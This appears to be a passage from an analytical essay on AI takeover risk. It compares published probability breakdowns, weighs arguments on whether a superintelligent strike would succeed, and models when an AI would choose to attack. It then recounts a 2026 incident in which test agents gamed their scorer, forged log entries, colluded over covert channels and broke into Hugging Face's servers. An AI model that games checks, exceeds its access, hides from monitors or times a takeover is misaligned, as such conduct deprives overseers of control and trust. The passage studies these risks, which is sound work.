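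Harms suggests replacing the five steps with two: whether anyone builds a superintelligence, and whether things turn out well if someone does. If someone does build one, he considers any estimate of disaster below 5 per cent overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate on the same condition is 2.9 per cent (2.6 divided by 0.9). The two-step version avoids most of the double counting, but it combines alignment, resistance and the AI's abilities in one number, so it cannot be used to estimate the odds of stopping an AI that has already turned out to be misaligned. Harms gives no percentage for those odds.

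### Could the AI win if nobody stopped it?

In his remaining step, Bentham's Bulldog gives a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence could not kill or otherwise disempower everyone. He lowered this from 30 per cent after learning that a finished model might soon run on an ordinary personal computer, when he had thought it would need a data centre. Such a system would have many more places to hide.

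He suggests that an AI might fail because it would need to run many experiments that people would notice, or because no cheap technology could kill everyone. He adds that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially if he had existed only inside a computer. Societies that conquered others also had armies and a lot of practical experimentation behind them.

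Harms replies that by this stage people have already failed to respond to any warning, so it may not matter if they see the experiments. Harms also argues that an AI could have money, human helpers and access to laboratories, and could copy itself almost instantly and operate machines anywhere in the world. Lacking a body would therefore be less of a handicap than the comparison with von Neumann suggests. In an email to Harms, Bentham's Bulldog accepted that some people would work for an AI and that it could have some robots built, but he still did not think it "totally certain" that this would be enough.

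Harms is partly right. The reasons for the 20 per cent mostly concern the difficulty of killing everyone, but the step also covers disempowerment. Harms notes that an AI could take control peacefully, for example by outcompeting people economically or persuading them to hand over power. Including disempowerment can change an estimate substantially. One participant in the *Roots of Disagreement* study, commenting on a post by Robins, gave a 20 to 30 per cent chance of "doom", including disempowerment, but less than 5 per cent for literal extinction. Someone who finds Bentham's Bulldog's two reasons persuasive could accept a 20 per cent chance of survival and still give a lower chance of humanity keeping power.

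The five steps also leave out some ways humanity could lose. Harms points out that a single power-hungry system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could end all natural life, even if nearly every other AI were safe. If that is possible, the alignment steps would have to succeed for every system able to build such a weapon, and the later steps would apply in many scenarios that Bentham's Bulldog counts as safe. He treats deliberate misuse of AI by people as a separate danger, with a probability of about 8 per cent.

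### Robins: a low total with poor odds of stopping the AI

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, updated a breakdown he first published in June 2025, when his total was 2.76 per cent. Both versions use a list of eleven claims drawn up by Liron Shapira, host of the programme Doom Debates. Anyone who does not expect disaster is supposed to believe at least one of them. Robins assigned probabilities to nearly all the claims and combined them.

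Two of the claims concern the later links. Robins reworded one to say that if a misaligned AGI emerges, people will be able to identify it and stop it from taking over the world. He gave this 20 per cent in 2025 and 30 per cent in 2026. The other is that a misaligned superintelligence will spare humanity, which he put at 1 per cent both times. The chance of losing to an AI that is misaligned and wants to expand its power is therefore:

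2025: 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.79

2026: 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.69

The post with 2.76 per cent in its title put humanity's chance of stopping such an AI, once it existed, at about one in five. The overall risk estimate was much lower, partly because Robins thought that such an AI might never exist. In 2025 he gave a 15 per cent chance that AGI would not arrive by 2040, a 30 per cent chance that intelligence brings moral goodness with it, a 50 per cent chance that AI would not try to "conquer the universe", and a 20 per cent chance that researchers could solve alignment for superintelligence. After including two smaller doubts, he put the probability of a hostile superintelligence at about 23 per cent and the probability of losing to one at about 18 per cent.

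Robins then added about 12 percentage points for worlds where AI does not turn against people but the future goes badly anyway, for instance because of what its owners do with it. This brought him to 30.6 per cent, which he multiplied by three discounts. One was 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had been wrong. Another was 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials did not seem worried. By far the largest was 0.2, because most superforecasters expected no catastrophe:

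0.306 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.028

The discounts multiply to 0.09, so his total could not have exceeded 9 per cent even if he had been certain of disaster at every step. He applied them only to the total and did not say whether the superforecasters' optimism should lower his estimate that a hostile AI would exist or his estimate that people would fail to stop it. The 79 per cent is therefore his estimate before he took account of anyone else's views.

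According to Shapira's notes to a recorded conversation with Robins, the post dates from 12 June 2025 and was last updated on 23 June, by which time the total was 3.38 per cent. Robins had halved his probability that AI would not try to conquer the universe but had not changed his odds of stopping a hostile AI.

### What changed in 2026

By August 2026, Robins had raised his total to 17.42 per cent, about five times his earlier updated figure, even though he had become more hopeful about stopping a misaligned AI. He now thought his method of discounting had been completely wrong, and he dropped two of the three discounts and weakened the other. These changes caused most of the increase, since his total before discounts rose only from 37.5 to 42.2 per cent.

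His later links can be separated from the rest of the new total:

| Part of the 2026 estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| A hostile superintelligence emerges | 47.5% |
| People fail to stop it and it does not spare them, given that it emerges | 69.3% |
| Both of these happen | 32.9% |
| The future goes badly without a hostile AI | 9.3% |
| Total before adjustment | 42.2% |

To allow for the superforecasters' scepticism, Robins gave their estimate a weight of 60 per cent and his own a weight of 40:

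0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42

The 0.88 per cent figure is the superforecasters' median estimate, in a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. It therefore excludes any loss of control without mass death. Robins calls the choice of weights largely arbitrary.

Robins's adjusted total does not determine the odds of stopping a hostile AI, because he does not say which steps account for the reduction from 42.22 to 17.42 per cent. If the whole reduction came from these odds, the chance of losing to a hostile superintelligence would fall from 69 to about 17 per cent. If it all came from earlier steps, that chance would stay at 69 per cent. The 69 per cent is therefore his opinion before he deferred to anyone else.

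Robins's 2025 argument about stopping a misaligned AI was mostly pessimistic. He said that companies were hurrying or skipping safety tests, and that rivalry between the United States and China gave governments a reason to accept risks. But he thought developers were reckless rather than suicidal, and would put their best engineers and security experts to work as soon as they detected a serious threat. He compared them to the Union army in the American Civil War, which made many mistakes and still won. His argument supports the view that people would try hard to stop an AI, but the Union army could lose battles and recover, which people might not be able to do against a superintelligence.

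Robins raised the figure to 30 per cent after a year of incidents in which AI systems escaped human control without causing a catastrophe, and companies and officials took notice. He wrote that the danger was arriving gradually and that events had disproved the fear of a sudden jump from harmless systems to ones capable of causing extinction. That overstates the evidence, because the incidents show only that some systems misbehave visibly before they are strong enough to take over. Later systems could still improve suddenly or learn to hide their aims. Robins raised his figure by only ten points because he still thinks developers would probably fail to identify and contain a rogue superintelligence in time.

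### Comparing the two breakdowns

Bentham's Bulldog and Robins (in 2025) reached nearly the same overall estimate for different reasons. Bentham's Bulldog thought AI would probably have acceptable aims and that people would probably shut it down if it didn't. Robins thought people would probably lose to a hostile AI, but then cut his overall estimate by more than 90% because other people were less worried.

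| Estimate | People stop the AI | AI cannot win, or spares people | Chance of losing | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | 60% | 20% | 32% | 2.6% |
| Robins, 2025 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 2.76% |
| Robins, 2026 | 30% | 1% | 69% | 17.42% |

Bentham's Bulldog's 32 per cent and Robins's 79 per cent differ partly because the two estimates start at different points. Bentham's Bulldog includes near misses by weaker systems, while Robins's wording starts with a misaligned AGI that has already emerged. If all of those near misses had to happen before a superintelligence existed, the comparable figure for Bentham's Bulldog would be the 80 per cent in his last step, close to Robins's 79.

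That agreement would be partly a coincidence, because Bentham's Bulldog's 20 per cent is the chance that the AI lacks the means to win, while Robins's is the chance that people manage to stop it. A reader who considers these separate possibilities could multiply the two chances of failure, 0.8 × 0.8, and get a 64 per cent chance that humanity loses. But Robins may have meant his figure to include an AI that is too weak to win, and the calculation would then count that possibility twice.

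### Writers who give only a total

Other well-known personal estimates are totals that do not separate these steps. Bentham's Bulldog cites about 10 per cent from Ord, 20 per cent from the researcher Carl Shulman, and about a third from both Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Lifland's 80 per cent for disempowerment after a severe failure comes from his earlier review of Carlsmith, and readers cannot tell from his newer total whether he still holds it. Shapira's figure of about 50 per cent for AI killing everyone within our lifetimes is also a total, although his list of claims led Robins to publish the separate steps.

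Harms says Yudkowsky avoids giving a probability, partly because his estimates have been very unstable. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 per cent sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. Harms does not assume that the AI is misaligned or has begun to act against human control, so even if the figure is right, it also includes Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment would fail.

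## Whether a decisive strike would succeed

Bentham's Bulldog gives an 80 per cent chance that a misaligned superintelligence would succeed in taking over if nobody had shut it down in time. This is one of the few published estimates for this final step, and it covers gradual takeovers as well as sudden ones. Most people who write about a strike argue about whether an AI would win without giving a probability. Their arguments can still narrow the range of reasonable estimates, because each applies only to certain kinds of AI and certain kinds of victory.

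### What a strike requires

To succeed, a decisive strike has to disable every group that could organise an effective defence, including groups with AI systems of their own. The AI must prepare without anyone discovering the plan and stopping it, and it must control enough of the physical world to carry the plan out. To keep running afterwards, it needs electricity, working chips, and people or machines to maintain them.

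To take control, an AI needs to end organised resistance, but it can leave most people alive. Killing everyone is harder because the AI also has to reach people who play no part in any defence.

### A lead over everyone at once

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term for a lead large enough to dominate all opponents combined. A lead over only the strongest opponent is not enough, because opponents may unite once they see what is happening.

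Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends largely on speed. Suppose one AI is six months ahead of ten equally strong rivals, and the power of all eleven doubles at the same steady rate. The leader's strength relative to a single rival is then:

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If power doubles once a year, a leader with a six-month head start on ten equal rivals is 1.4 times as strong as each of them but has only 14 per cent of their combined strength, which amounts to a modest commercial lead. If power doubles every month, the same head start makes the leader 64 times as strong as each rival and more than six times as strong as all ten together, which is a decisive strategic advantage.

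The case for a single dominant AI is therefore strongest if AI systems start improving themselves very quickly. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes the main dispute about this. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. The calculation also treats power as a single quantity, but an AI could double its research skill every month without doubling its control of factories or armies.

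According to a summary by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, Bostrom's superintelligence can also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop. Such an AI would win nearly every time it tried, because it would try only when humans were unlikely to stop it.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems wouldn't need superintelligence to defeat humanity. He imagines a system, arriving in about 2036, that can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, by the estimates he uses.

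That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks the copies could soon number in the billions, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same machines. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

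Karnofsky accepts that switching off servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe from shutdown, for instance on property owned by human allies. He also expects businesses to be using AI throughout the economy by then, possibly including in robots and weapons. If they aren't, he thinks the danger may be greater in many ways, because a single AI that copied itself would face little competition for server space.

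The exact number of copies matters less than his explicit starting assumption that AI systems coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, which he makes in order to ask what would happen next. Several hundred million workers with one purpose would be a formidable opponent. But if only one copy in a thousand joined in, there would be a few hundred thousand rebels, and the other copies might be helping to defend humanity.

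Karnofsky has since moved to Anthropic, where his wife is president. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be in coordination between AI systems, especially those at different companies. He thought people would be in deep trouble if almost all the systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons. He also put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 if people remain reckless. That figure covers the whole future of AI, including the danger that people use it to seize power, so it isn't an estimate of whether a strike would succeed.

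### What "superintelligence" already assumes

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim about a strike. They titled the relevant chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "We'd Lose". In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the book's online supplement, they write that humanity "has essentially already lost" once its opponent is a rogue superintelligence.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for expecting a strike to succeed. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so an AI could think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes and hold far more in memory. Most importantly, it could use science that people have not discovered yet to find strategies that no human can anticipate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a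 modern army.

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. That figure covers the whole chain of events, so if Yudkowsky had in mind a misaligned AI that people fail to stop, he must have put the chance of their failing once it acted at 99.5 per cent or higher. Soares, in his review of Carlsmith, gives a lower figure of 95 per cent for the later steps.

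Much of this confidence comes from how superintelligence is defined. Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively", including at inventing technology, planning and plotting. By definition, then, such an AI would out-think the scientists, generals and security staff trying to stop it.

But the definition doesn't specify how much the AI controls when the contest begins. A superintelligence that already writes most of the world's software is in a much stronger position than one in a single data centre whose owners have become suspicious. Kraus argues more generally that intelligence is not the same as power.

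The cavalry comparison has the same gap, because the modern army in it arrives with its weapons already made. A modern engineer stranded alone in 1825 would know a great deal that the cavalry did not, but would still need mines, furnaces and many years of other people's work to turn that knowledge into weapons. The comparison does show that people shouldn't feel safe merely because they can't think of a way to lose, since an officer in 1825 could not have described the weapons that would defeat him.

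### Physical work and the people who do it

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, that a superintelligence running on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans. At that speed it would do about 27 years of human thinking in a day. The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that faster thought would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon limit it.

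Suppose human researchers need ten years to develop a technology, with nine years spent thinking and one spent on experiments that can't be hurried. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours, but the experiments would still take a year, so the project would go only about ten times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to avoid most of this delay by replacing many experiments with simulations, extracting more from existing data, designing its technology with generous margins for error, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If these methods cut the year of experiments to five weeks, the project would go about a hundred times faster. Kraus accepts that such methods could yield very large gains but doubts that they would make every invention easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

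The delay gives people time to discover the work and stop it. If they had a 10 per cent chance of doing so each month, a year-long project would stay hidden only 28 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 90 per cent for a five-week project.

An AI also depends on people to operate the power stations and chip factories it needs. A strike that killed or scattered those workers too early could shut down the AI as well. The AI could instead force or pay people to keep working, but people who can run a power grid can also sabotage it. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that an early strike would succeed, though it weakens as automation spreads. RAND, an American research organisation, has warned that a software update may one day be enough to let hostile AI systems control millions of robots. It also said that existing safety practices for such machines could reduce the risk if people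 apply them properly.

### Rivals and informers

Like Aschenbrenner, Kraus thinks rival AI systems might stop any one of them from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, much as Carlsmith did, that nobody would know how to keep those rivals on humanity's side. Kraus answers that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

AI systems might not need to communicate to conspire against humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares them to two criminals who have agreed to say they were in a café. If the criminals know each other well enough, each can guess how the other will fill in the details. Similarly, AI systems with different aims could each work out that the others would side against humans, and act on it.

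The café story works because the two criminals know each other well and both want to stay out of prison. AI systems from different companies may understand each other less well, and one that reported the plot might expect a reward from its owners. Suppose a plan needs the silence of 20 systems, each with a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the plan stays secret only 36 per cent of the time:

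0.95²⁰ = 0.36

If all 20 are copies of one model, they will probably make the same choice, and the figure could be close to 95 per cent. Having many different kinds of AI system therefore offers more protection than just having many systems.

Even an imperfect split between responsible and rogue AI systems could help. Karnofsky thinks that the side with 90 per cent of the resources has usually won in the past, and that AI systems at several responsible companies could detect and fight the rogue ones.

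### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the project, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they counted only complete extinction as success. Vermeer described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American.

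The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. It then examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, three dangers that people often regard as existential.

They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or a much more extreme form of climate change, but they thought either would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. An event that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

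Vermeer lists four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction: it would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and carry on without human support. The team concluded that an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but found it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally. Only the last three bear on whether an attempt would succeed, since the first concerns whether the AI makes one at all.

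RAND's team published no probability that a strike would succeed and doubted that such forecasts help policymakers. Its findings suggest that a single strike would rarely kill everyone, because an AI would need to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. They are much less informative about whether an AI could take control, since that would not require killing most people.

An AI could also take control before causing extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked over whatever it planned to do next. A dispersed population would then be much weaker protection. Someone who finds RAND's analysis convincing should give a low probability to extinction in a single strike, but could still give a high probability to a strike that takes control.

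### Who attempts, and when

The odds of success also depend on which systems choose to try. Suppose an AI values victory at W, continuing to wait at S, and being caught at C, all on the same scale. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth more to it than waiting when:

pW + (1 − p)C > S

which rearranges to:

p > (S − C) / (W − C)

With W = 100, S = 40 and C = 0, the AI attempts a takeover only if it thinks the odds are better than 40 per cent. Changing one value at a time changes the threshold a good deal:

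| Situation | W | S | C | Odds the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| It expects to gain power by waiting | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| It expects its developer to replace it soon | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| It expects mild treatment if caught | 100 | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| It has little to gain from ruling | 50 | 40 | 0 | 80% |

Karnofsky thinks waiting would often be an AI's best plan. If it stays helpful and honest, people will keep giving it more responsibility and making AI more capable, until it can act with little resistance. He thinks one of its worst options would be an attack that angered everyone but didn't give it control, because people could still slow AI down or shut it off.

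An AI that waits for a better chance to strike risks being replaced by a newer model, which may not share its aims. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning if it strikes now and a 90 per cent chance if it strikes next year, and that it gains nothing if it is replaced first. If the chance of replacement within the year is 30 per cent, waiting gives it a 0.7 × 90 = 63 per cent chance of winning, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 60 per cent, waiting gives it only a 0.4 × 90 = 36 per cent chance, so it strikes now. In this example, replacing models quickly would bring the attempt forward but cut the AI's chance of winning from 63 to 40 per cent.

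All of this assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. Imagine 100 systems that each get one opportunity to strike. Ninety have a true chance of success of 10 per cent, and the other ten have a 70 per cent chance. If each system strikes only when it puts its chance at 40 per cent or more, and all of them judge accurately, only the ten with a 70 per cent chance will strike, and on average seven will succeed.

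Now suppose each system mistakes a bad opportunity for a good one, or a good one for a bad one, a fifth of the time. Eighteen of the 90 with bad opportunities strike, along with eight of the ten with good ones:

18 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.7 = 7.4

So 26 systems strike and about seven win, a success rate of 28 per cent, although each believed its chance was 70 per cent. Systems are as likely to underestimate their chances as to overestimate them, but bad opportunities far outnumber good ones, and a system that underestimates its chances doesn't strike. A system that understood how unreliable its judgement was would see that its real odds were below 40 per cent and wait. The early attempts should therefore come mostly from systems that overrate their chances, and Karnofsky expects some AI systems to cause trouble even when it is unwise for them. A run of failed attempts by such systems would be weak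 evidence about the odds of stopping one that is patient and judges its chances accurately.

### How high a probability the arguments support

A probability of success above 90 per cent seems reasonable for an AI that is far more capable than all of humanity, already works throughout the economy and can choose when to strike. Such a system would have time to deal with its dependence on people, and it would probably wait until it had. The main reason to doubt its success would then be any other AI systems of similar strength that were still on the human side.

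The arguments support a much lower figure for an AI that is only slightly ahead of people, because it would still need human labour, its experiments would take time, and it would be more likely to misjudge its chances. The main reason not to go too low is Karnofsky's argument that many AI systems of roughly human ability could win together if nearly all of them took part. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also raises the possibility that highly destructive ideas are within reach of minds only mildly better than ours. That would mostly raise the odds of mass death, because an AI that still depended on people might destroy itself along with them.

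Like Carlsmith's 40 per cent, a single figure for "a strike" averages over very different cases. Suppose success has a probability of 95 per cent for the far superior AI and 20 per cent for the one slightly ahead. If 30 per cent of strikes come from far superior systems, the average is:

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 20 = 42.5 per cent

If 70 per cent do, it is 72.5 per cent. Two people who agree about how each contest would go could still publish figures 30 points apart if they disagree about which kind of AI would strike first.

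## What real incidents show about detection and response

No AI has attempted a decisive strike, but in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People at both companies had to notice that the agents had gained unauthorized access and then revoke it, which is what Carlsmith means by correction. The case therefore offers some evidence about a step that forecasters had mostly estimated by judgement alone.

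### How the attack grew

OpenAI's technical report says the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company had trained to be persistent and had never meant to release.

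Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another through a shared store of software packages, which they turned into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

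Faults in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, yet the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was to fool the scorer, rather than to steal answers.

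Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, gained administrator-level control over part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

### Five chances to notice

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had picked up signs of trouble well before the attack.

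| Date in 2026 | Who noticed, and what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after heavy use by agents had made the package store unavailable | OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
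| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies realized the agents were OpenAI's on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents held stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

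The length of the delay depends on the starting point. OpenAI acted less than two days after the alert of 19 July, 12 days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and about 55 days after its staff first saw the behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before the company understood what had happened.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the earlier signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. Carlsmith's account of correction begins with noticing, and this case shows that an organisation can notice something without understanding it. A forecaster who gives one probability for "people detect the AI"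 may overlook that difference.

OpenAI's repairs in early July also failed quickly. The company removed a shared credential and blocked the routes that agents had used to reach the internet. On 8 July, agents that OpenAI had trained while the old message board existed built a new one by writing messages in folder names. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. So even after one group of agents was removed, another group could use what the first had gained.

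### Containment, with some luck

Much of the response gives grounds for optimism. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym altogether. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended training and use of the research model and of others derived from it.

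The test conditions were also unusually permissive. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company could detect similar behaviour in ordinary use better than this incident suggests. But developers train and test their newest and most capable models before releasing them, and these safeguards were missing at that stage.

The attack also ended partly by chance. METR found that around the start of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators it had identified. It does not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, before the company cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face might have stopped a larger attack too, but nobody knows how much harder that would have been.

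Defenders had help from AI, as Carlsmith expected, but it wasn't easy to get. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AI providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own hardware to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. Estimates that assume friendly AI systems will help contain hostile ones should allow for defenders having trouble finding a model they can use.

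According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst of them.

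A full log would still leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Imagine 100 groups of agents that act without permission, of which 80 are careless and 20 are hiding. Suppose people notice 95 per cent of the careless groups and 30 per cent of the hidden ones, and contain every group they notice:

0.95 × 80 + 0.30 × 20 = 76 + 6 = 82

The public record would show 82 incidents, all successfully contained. But 18 groups would still be at large, 14 of them hiding, and the true failure rate against hidden groups would be 70 per cent. A perfect public record is therefore compatible with very poor odds against AI that hides, which is the kind that matters most for the later links.

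### Agents that barely thought about people

Most of the agents in July were the careless kind. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples the investigators found, an agent submitted a malicious code change and described it misleadingly. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

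The agents' interest in the test also limited what they tried to do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from the hardest 22 per cent. They gained access and shared tools, which is power-seeking in the sense used here, but mainly to get a passing score. An AI with lasting aims would want to keep its access after the test ended. It would also have reason to avoid the heavy network traffic and conspicuous account activity that set off OpenAI's alerts.

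Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, argued in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this carelessness may not hold in other conditions. The agents had read a paper describing the test and planned around the scorer they believed it described. If they had read that people would check the results, she thinks, they would probably have put similar effort into fooling people. For example, they could have tried to read the staff's internal messages to see whether anyone was suspicious. She does not think this would have been obviously harder than what they did.

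Some evidence already supports her view. The agents developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and METR found such false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All of these entries were small and fairly obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out larger deceptions, since better ones would have been harder to find.

The three investigators had six days on site to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, according to Greenblatt. Cotra said the inquiry had no protection against a model that lied about what it had read, though this does not mean that it lied. If people need AI to investigate AI, a hidden group of agents could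 escape correction by corrupting the investigators' tools.

The case is more informative about whether AI systems would act together. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to help the others. The July attack makes Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would cooperate against humans more plausible for copies of one model in similar situations, but it provides little evidence about systems from rival companies.

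METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. Both questions matter a great deal for forecasting what later models will do.

### Would people act on the warning?

Even a contained incident could improve the odds if people responded by fixing the underlying problem, but Carlsmith had already given reasons to doubt that they would. In 2026, some advocates of halting AI development proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. They applied these conditions to pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, and left escaped AI systems for later work. The last column below shows how the conditions apply to the Hugging Face attack.

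| Condition | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The event actually happens | Met |
| Timing | People still have time to prevent something worse | Probably met |
| Vividness | The harm makes a strong impression | Weak, since daily life went on as usual |
| Suddenness | Events come quickly enough to create a shared moment | Partly met, since the main findings took six weeks to emerge |
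| Surprise | People see something they had thought implausible | Met, even for some specialists |
| Attribution | People can see that AI was responsible | Met, since OpenAI named its own models |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Mixed |
| Available response | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Partly met |

How vividly people remember an attack depends more on the disruption it causes than on the technical skill behind it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the shutdown that followed led to panic buying. The attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it. The Hugging Face attack was technically remarkable, but it did not leave anyone without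 fuel or electricity.

Perhaps for that reason, public alarm came late. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the implications. After METR's report appeared on 26 August, Platformer described a new debate over whether lawmakers should build ways to control the pace of AI development. In September, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He had accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that many readers were shocked to learn that AI researchers routinely put the odds of human extinction at 10 or 20 per cent.

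The Hugging Face attack surprised not only the public but also Cotra, who had been thinking about such risks professionally. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she had got wrong before the investigation, including the number of agents and their willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group.

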